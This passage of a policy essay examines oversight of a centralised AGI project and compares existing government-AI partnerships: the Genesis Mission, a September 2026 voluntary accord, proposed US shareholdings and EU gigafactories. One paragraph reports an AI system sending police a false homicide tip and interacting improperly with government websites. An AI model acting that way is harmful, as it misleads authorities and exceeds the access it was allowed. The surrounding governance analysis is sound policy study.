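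She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules strictly would probably mean long pauses. A consortium with competitors would need the law to impose the same thresholds on everyone. Even a centralised project would face pressure to relax the standard if a foreign project were close behind.

The auditors would check whether staff follow the rules and whether the rules work. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint but take no part in deciding whether to go ahead, so that enthusiasm for the project would be less likely to bias its estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting a special inspector general in charge of the audits, like the one who monitored American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records, and the Defense Department must send its inspector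 general's findings to Congress twice a year and, except for secret material, publish them within 60 days. The scheme would be much stricter than the outside audits that companies promised in the White House accord.

Oversight would still depend on the president's restraint, because a president could replace the auditors and the board instead of ignoring them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate those who had sued. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the member's term ended.

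Staff who disagree with a decision could take it to a panel outside their own chain of command, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and appeal if they lost. A representative could argue the case for them so that they stayed anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a panel that must resolve the dispute to a mailbox that leaders may ignore. Whether American whistleblower law protects people who use such channels is still untested. The law also protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that is hard to prove for a risk that experts disagree about. She would therefore extend protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

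Staff in a secret project would struggle to stay anonymous when reporting a decision that only a dozen people know about. An internal panel is also the wrong place for a complaint about the project's leaders. Staff would need a legal way to take such a complaint, with the secret evidence, to members of Congress from both parties.

Automated research could move too fast for any of these overseers to follow. If AI made research 30 times faster, the work done between two quarterly reports would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore also require a report whenever effective compute grew by a set factor or a model showed a listed capability, and would put a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. The limit is probably more important, because a five-person board could not review the work 30 times faster.

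### What could make a powerful project obey

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. If a board votes against a training run, someone still has to switch off the chips, so a check is useful only if it works when the project's leaders refuse to cooperate.

Competitors with their own chips can keep exposing the project's mistakes without its permission. But domestic rivals check the government less effectively than they check each other. According to Mayer Brown, another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request and after telling the government who the partners were. Anthropic was still under its export order that day. Two competing companies were therefore restricting their best models to satisfy the same government, so some of the project's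 competitors should be in other countries.

Courts can protect a company or an employee against a government, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but they are slow and can act only when somebody brings a case. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the June export order, which lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits need to get started. Courts also rely on other officials to enforce their judgments, and might have nobody to do so if the project's AI had replaced many of those officials.

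Legislatures have more power over the project if its legal authority expires regularly. To change a permanent law against the president's wishes, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the law expires every year, a simple majority in either house can end the project's authority by refusing to renew it. Congress could also require the project to pay its income into the Treasury, so that it had to ask Congress for money each year. Expiry dates are a much weaker check once renewal becomes routine, as it has for the Defense Production Act. Legislators would also hesitate to shut down a project the government depended on, and a project that was out of control might continue without legal authority.

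Chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed every few months would physically enforce a legal expiry date. They are the only check discussed here that could stop a training run without the cooperation of the people running it. They would work only if nobody found a way around the controls. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government that did could gain a large lead while every other government's chips were still restricted. Under an agreement that relied only on inspections, the other governments could respond to a violation at once, but the agreement would not prevent it. Partners could combine the two approaches by using restricted chips for the joint project and keeping some unrestricted chips at home.

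Partners can also threaten to withdraw, but this works only if their departure would hurt. Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement between two rival blocs helps to show when a lead government might break its promises. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Breaking the agreement first is worth

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

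They suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, so breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the chance of winning. Keeping it is worth 1, so breaking it is the better choice if that chance is above 74%. Suppose partners with half the data centres and a copy of the weights could limit the lead government's chance of winning to 60%. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 0.81, and the government would do better to keep it. If the partners had only their votes, its chance might be 95%, and breaking the agreement would be worth 1.28.

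The result depends on what leaders believe. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would break the agreement if its chance of winning were above 67%. One that kept the original 10% risk but valued winning at 2 would break it above 56%. The model also treats each bloc as a single decision-maker, although a leader might gain personally from a move that was bad for the country. Partners should therefore seek a wide margin before the first large training run, while the lead government still needs their money, chipmaking machines and electricity and may accept foreign data centres and shared keys in return. A partner offered only votes at that stage would probably do better to fund a competing project.

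## Judging existing partnerships between governments and AI companies

Existing partnerships between governments and AI companies pool far less than a joint AGI project would, though this isn't always obvious from their announcements. Six questions help show what a partnership involves: what the partners pool, whether they train a frontier model together, who decides, who gets access, who can inspect the work, and how members or voters can end it. The answers differ widely among the Genesis Mission Consortium, the safety accord of September 2026, the proposals for the US government to own shares in AI companies, and the EU's AI gigafactories.

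### The Genesis Mission Consortium

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It gives the Energy Department the less dramatic task of building a platform that combines the department's supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI tools, including models specialised in particular sciences. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

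The department added a consortium on 9 February 2026 to bring in companies and other outside partners. The consortium mainly brings its members together. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists its activities as helping members find partners, publicising funding, holding events and running working groups on subjects such as data standards and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for the department, administers the consortium. By July the members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear-security sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations (Department of Energy, 2026).

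By then, members had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026). The other six partners account for the remaining $400 million. The July and October totals may overlap, so adding them could count some contributions twice.

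The pledges are probably worth less than they sound. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's contribution is spread over five years, an average of $200 million a year. Compute credits also cost companies less to provide than their face value. If a company values its credits at the price it charges customers, and the computing costs it half that, a $200 million pledge costs it $100 million. Credits are also useful only when chips are available. 凤凰网 notes that cloud computing is already scarce and expensive, and that it is unclear how the companies will reserve capacity for scientists.

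Even at face value, $2.4 billion is 2.4% of the cost of a $100 billion data centre. The government's own share is larger, as more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of this may come at the expense of other science, though according to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

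The government makes the main decisions. Under the executive order, the energy secretary sets priorities within the department and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Companies can influence the work through the working groups and what they choose to offer, but neither the order nor the announcement of the consortium gives them a vote.

Joining the consortium also commits a company to very little. RTI International says members will work together "under future project agreements", and ExecutiveGov describes several kinds of contract the mission uses for this, including cooperative research agreements with the national laboratories. The most detailed published terms are in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). They apply to teams that win project funding, which is separate from consortium membership.

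These terms make a project easy to inspect and leave. The department pays when a team reaches agreed milestones, and reviews after six months whether the project should continue. Either side can withdraw on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. The department's inspector general and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, have unrestricted access to records relevant to the funded research. Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part. If a team disputes the department's decision to end its project, it can appeal only to another official in the department, whose decision is final.

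The audit rights are strong but narrow. If an AI company joined a team building a model of fusion reactors, the agreement would let auditors examine that project's records, but not the company's next frontier model unless the company had made it part of the project.

The Genesis Mission is not a joint AGI project, mainly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still train their frontier models separately. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the mission had chosen 297 separate projects by October. The partners share laboratories, data and computing time, and a team may build a specialised model, but they do not have to stop competing or agree on how one powerful model should behave or who may use it. Arguments about the dangers of a centralised project therefore mostly do not apply to the consortium in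 its present form, and its success would be little evidence that rival companies could train a frontier model together.

That could change. The executive order calls for computers capable of large-scale training, and the sample agreement lists "self-improving AI models" as part of the mission's purpose. A government that had gathered the computers, data and staff in one place could later use them to build a general-purpose model. The clearest signs would be a single training run that used much of the platform's computing power, or a rule barring members from training competing models.

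A more immediate risk is that laboratories will come to depend on the donors. Suppose a laboratory spends five years building its experiments around one company's free AI tools. When the credits run out, it must pay whatever the company charges or rebuild its software. If several companies donate, the laboratory can avoid much of this dependence by testing its work on at least two companies' models from the start.

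The next president could revoke the executive order with a signature. Congress could also cut the mission's funding, although it does not control the donated credits. The energy secretary must report each year on the mission's progress and its private partnerships, and the first report was due on 24 November 2026. The reports go to the president through the science adviser and the budget director, but the order does not require anyone to publish them, so voters may have to judge the mission largely from press releases.

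### The accord of September 2026

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 pools even less. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but did not commit to sharing computing power, staff or models.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, described it as a voluntary statement of principles. Johnson's description is more useful, because a company can abandon its promises without breaking a law. The accord's effect is also hard to measure, because some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

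Each company sets its own controls, works with its own auditor and reports to its own board, although Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other". A company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Suppose there are five auditors, and each has an independent 60% chance of objecting to a serious flaw. If the government assigned one at random, the auditor would object 60% of the time. If the company knew all five opinions in advance and could hire any auditor who didn't object, it would face an objection only if all five objected, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Real companies can't predict an auditor's findings so well, but being able to choose still gives them an advantage.

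The board committee has a similar weakness, since directors may find it hard to act on an unfavorable report at a company whose founders control most of the votes. The committee could still be valuable because it gives a written warning to people with legal duties to the company, who could not easily claim ignorance if an accident followed.

Experts disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that it tried to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after recent hacking incidents. Companies do sometimes choose to hold back without a law requiring it, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But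 the accord has no penalties, so the public cannot use it to require the same caution from a company that disagrees.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests.

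Those two goals will sometimes conflict, as they did for the Atomic Energy Commission. If a serious accident justified a long pause, the same officials would have to decide whether to accept losing ground to China. Several of them run agencies with considerable powers over AI companies, and the Pentagon is also a major customer. But a presidential announcement does not create new legal powers, so the force has to rely on those agencies or on persuasion.

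The force soon made the arrangement sound less voluntary. Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the White House then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. The force warned that this process "is not optional."

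A company would be unwise to ignore that warning, whatever its legal basis, because the government had already used an export order and a supply-chain label against Anthropic that year. But an unwritten duty is worse than a written rule. Companies can't be sure which incidents count or how quickly they must report them, and officials can treat critics more strictly than friends. By contrast, California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, defines a critical safety incident, normally gives the developer 15 days to report one, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

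The accord left open that its steps could become laws and regulations over time. Three weeks later, VandeHei and Allen still described the federal government as largely hands-off and Trump as uninterested in new regulation. Until a rule exists, courts have little to enforce, and voters have no law to repeal and can only elect people who would pass one.

### What a government shareholding would change

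Owning shares would give the government a more lasting connection with AI companies, but not necessarily more control. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, repeats reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a public fund could pay some of the returns to American households. By October, according to VandeHei and Allen, Altman was suggesting a 5% stake in OpenAI, held through a sovereign wealth fund like Alaska's. An earlier version would have covered each of the leading companies. The plan was still preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.

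The government has recently acquired shares in other technology companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, in exchange for shares. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to hand over about 1% of its equity. A donated stake in OpenAI would be different, because the government would pay nothing for it. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the gift would be worth $50 billion, and it would be reasonable to ask what the company expected in return. It might expect protection from a worse outcome, such as the 50% public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

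A 5% shareholder cannot decide what a company trains, when it releases a model or who may use it. It could not choose OpenAI's directors either, because a nonprofit foundation appoints them under the company's October 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so 5% of them would carry about 2.5%. If a company issued 25% more shares and gave the government none, a 5% government stake would also shrink to 4%.

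As a shareholder in OpenAI, the government would gain some minor rights. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of the company sue directors who fail to do this. Shareholders can also ask to see certain company records for a proper purpose. These rights might help in a dispute, but they are much weaker than a regulator's power to demand test results or forbid a sale, so a government that wants to control AI companies would do better to pass a law.

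The financial return would be modest, too. If the leading AI companies together made a taxable profit of $100 billion in a year, the government would collect $21 billion in corporate tax at the current federal rate of 21%. If the companies paid out the remaining $79 billion, a 5% stake would earn about $4 billion more. Shared among roughly 130 million households, that would be about $30 each, compared with about $300 from Sanders's 50% stake.

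As the tax example shows, the government already has a bigger financial interest in the companies it regulates than a stake would give it. But a tax on all companies gives it little reason to care which of them succeeds, because it collects the same rate from a newcomer as from OpenAI. A stake in OpenAI loses value when customers move to a competitor, so officials in charge of the fund would have a reason to oppose a rule that helped newcomers, or to delay a safety investigation until the shares had risen.

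Owning part of every leading company would remove a government's favouritism among them but give it a financial interest in their merging. In the earlier example, two competitors would earn $40 billion each, or $90 billion as a monopoly. A government with 5% of both would receive $4 billion a year while they competed and $4.5 billion if they merged, but the merger would cost customers $35 billion a year. A government that cared about its citizens would block the merger, but a public fund manager hired to maximise returns might recommend it.

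The fund could take some simple precautions that would help. It could hold non-voting shares, have managers who did not answer to the AI regulator, and own a small part of the whole stock market instead of a few chosen companies. Investing in the whole market would give the public a share of the gains from AI even if those gains went to companies that don't exist yet. It would do almost nothing to restrain AI companies, but that is a disadvantage only if people expect to regulate them through ownership.

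### For and against government control

Adam Thierer opposes even small government stakes in AI companies. Writing for the R Street Institute, he calls full government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation, and argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. His main objection is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Companies find out by competing, and many fail, but once the government is a co-owner, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches those companies should pursue. Thierer also fears for free speech, because a government that partly owned widely used AI systems could influence their output. He would instead address AI's risks and the distribution of wealth through generally applicable regulations and broad taxes.

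The argument from discovery is strong against a project that replaced all competing developers, since a mistaken choice of method could hold back a whole country. It is weaker against a passive stake of 5%, which would not require officials to choose any technical approach. This does not undermine Thierer's preference for general taxes, because a tax can raise the same money without giving the government favourites. His case depends more on real competition. If very few companies could afford to train frontier models, customers would have little choice and competition would reveal less about which methods work.

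Spencer Ackerman distrusts the owners of AI companies. He points out that the public cannot see into the laboratories and so cannot tell whether their leaders are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors. Either, he argues, would be a reason not to leave them in charge. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If the people building a technology believe that, Ackerman finds it hard to see why private shareholders should own it.

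One of Ackerman's examples is less fair. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He reads the bill as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release in advance does not make smaller harms legal. People could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. He would have a stronger argument if he asked why Anthropic should help choose the threshold.

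A more serious problem with nationalisation is that distrust of company owners doesn't show that the government would be more trustworthy. The Manhattan Project was also hidden from the public, and a federal judge found in August 2026 that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. If the president directed the only frontier developer, no independent developer would be left to refuse such pressure. Ackerman's argument that outsiders can't see what the laboratories are doing supports compulsory inspection at least as well as it does public ownership, and inspection would leave several companies in place.

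Thierer and Ackerman disagree partly because they fear different people. Someone who shares both fears has reason to want strict regulation of separate companies. That position would fail if regulators could not keep up with the companies, in which case Ackerman's proposal would look better. It would also fail if complying were so expensive that only the largest companies survived, as many free-market critics expect.

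### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories would pool more substantial resources than the accord or a minority stake. Public bodies and private investors would jointly pay for these very large data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion to finance four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. By summer it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, though these did not commit anyone to build.

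In January 2026, the Council of the EU amended the regulation that governs EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The amendment gives EuroHPC the legal basis to support gigafactories. Each gigafactory still needs a consortium to win a competitive selection, raise private money and sign an agreement with its public funders.

Under the amended rules, the EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital costs, and the participating countries must at least match its contribution. If a site cost €4 billion, the EU could pay up to €680 million. If national governments paid the same amount, the private partners would have to pay the remaining €2.64 billion, or 66%. They would also take much of the commercial risk, since a data centre full of ageing chips loses value quickly if it doesn't attract customers.

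In return, the public funders receive computing time, which they can offer to researchers, start-ups and public bodies. If the time is proportional to their investment, the EU's 17% share of a 100,000-chip site would equal full-time use of 17,000 chips, and the national governments would get the same amount. That is several times the roughly 5,000 chips that one of the EU's smaller AI factories can afford. But the public share would probably have to serve hundreds of users, while a single company training a frontier model might want the whole site for months.

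Customers sharing a gigafactory can each train and keep their own models, and anyone may build a competing data centre. The risk of concentrated power is therefore low at first and comes mainly from how computing time is scheduled. If the largest private partner were also an AI developer, it could give itself the best months and leave its competitors with short, interrupted sessions. A fair contract would set aside the public share of computing time in advance, publish the rules for allocating the rest and let customers appeal to someone outside the consortium.

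EU auditors and anti-fraud investigators can trace EU spending, but that does not tell them whether a customer's model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act deals with model safety separately and applies to powerful models sold in Europe, wherever their developers train them. This separation is sensible because a public body that needs customers for its data centre has a reason to be lenient with them.

Voters have indirect ways to end the scheme. Member governments can change the regulation or refuse to contribute. The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, so the governments and the European Parliament can also reconsider the scheme when they set the next one. Public funders would find it harder to withdraw after a site opens, because they would have spent their money at the start and could recover it only through the promised computing hours.

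### The answers side by side

None of the four arrangements involves jointly training frontier models. The last row lists the facts that matter most for judging them but that the public announcements and published terms do not establish.

| Question | Genesis Mission Consortium | September 2026 accord | Proposed US shareholdings | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the partners pool? | Scientific data, laboratories, AI tools and computing time | Common promises about safety controls | A share of profits | Money, chips and data centres |
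| Do they train a frontier model together? | No; separate scientific projects | No | No | No; customers train their own |
| Who decides? | The energy secretary and the president's science adviser | Each company | Company directors and controlling shareholders | EuroHPC selects the sites; each consortium runs its own |
| Who gets access? | Approved researchers and partners | No change | No change | Public users and paying customers |
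| Who can inspect? | Federal auditors, for funded projects | An outside auditor that works with the company | Regulators as before, plus limited shareholder rights | EU auditors for the money; AI regulators for the models |
| How can it end? | Either side can leave a project in 30 days; a president can revoke the order | A company can stop complying | The fund can sell its shares, within the terms of the gift | Governments can stop funding new sites; contracts bind existing ones |
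| What remains open? | How much computing time the pledges will provide, and when; whether members vote on anything | How companies choose auditors; whether the public sees the findings; the legal basis for compulsory incident reports | The size of the stakes, the voting rights and what the companies get in return | Each site's timetable rules and the private partners' rights |
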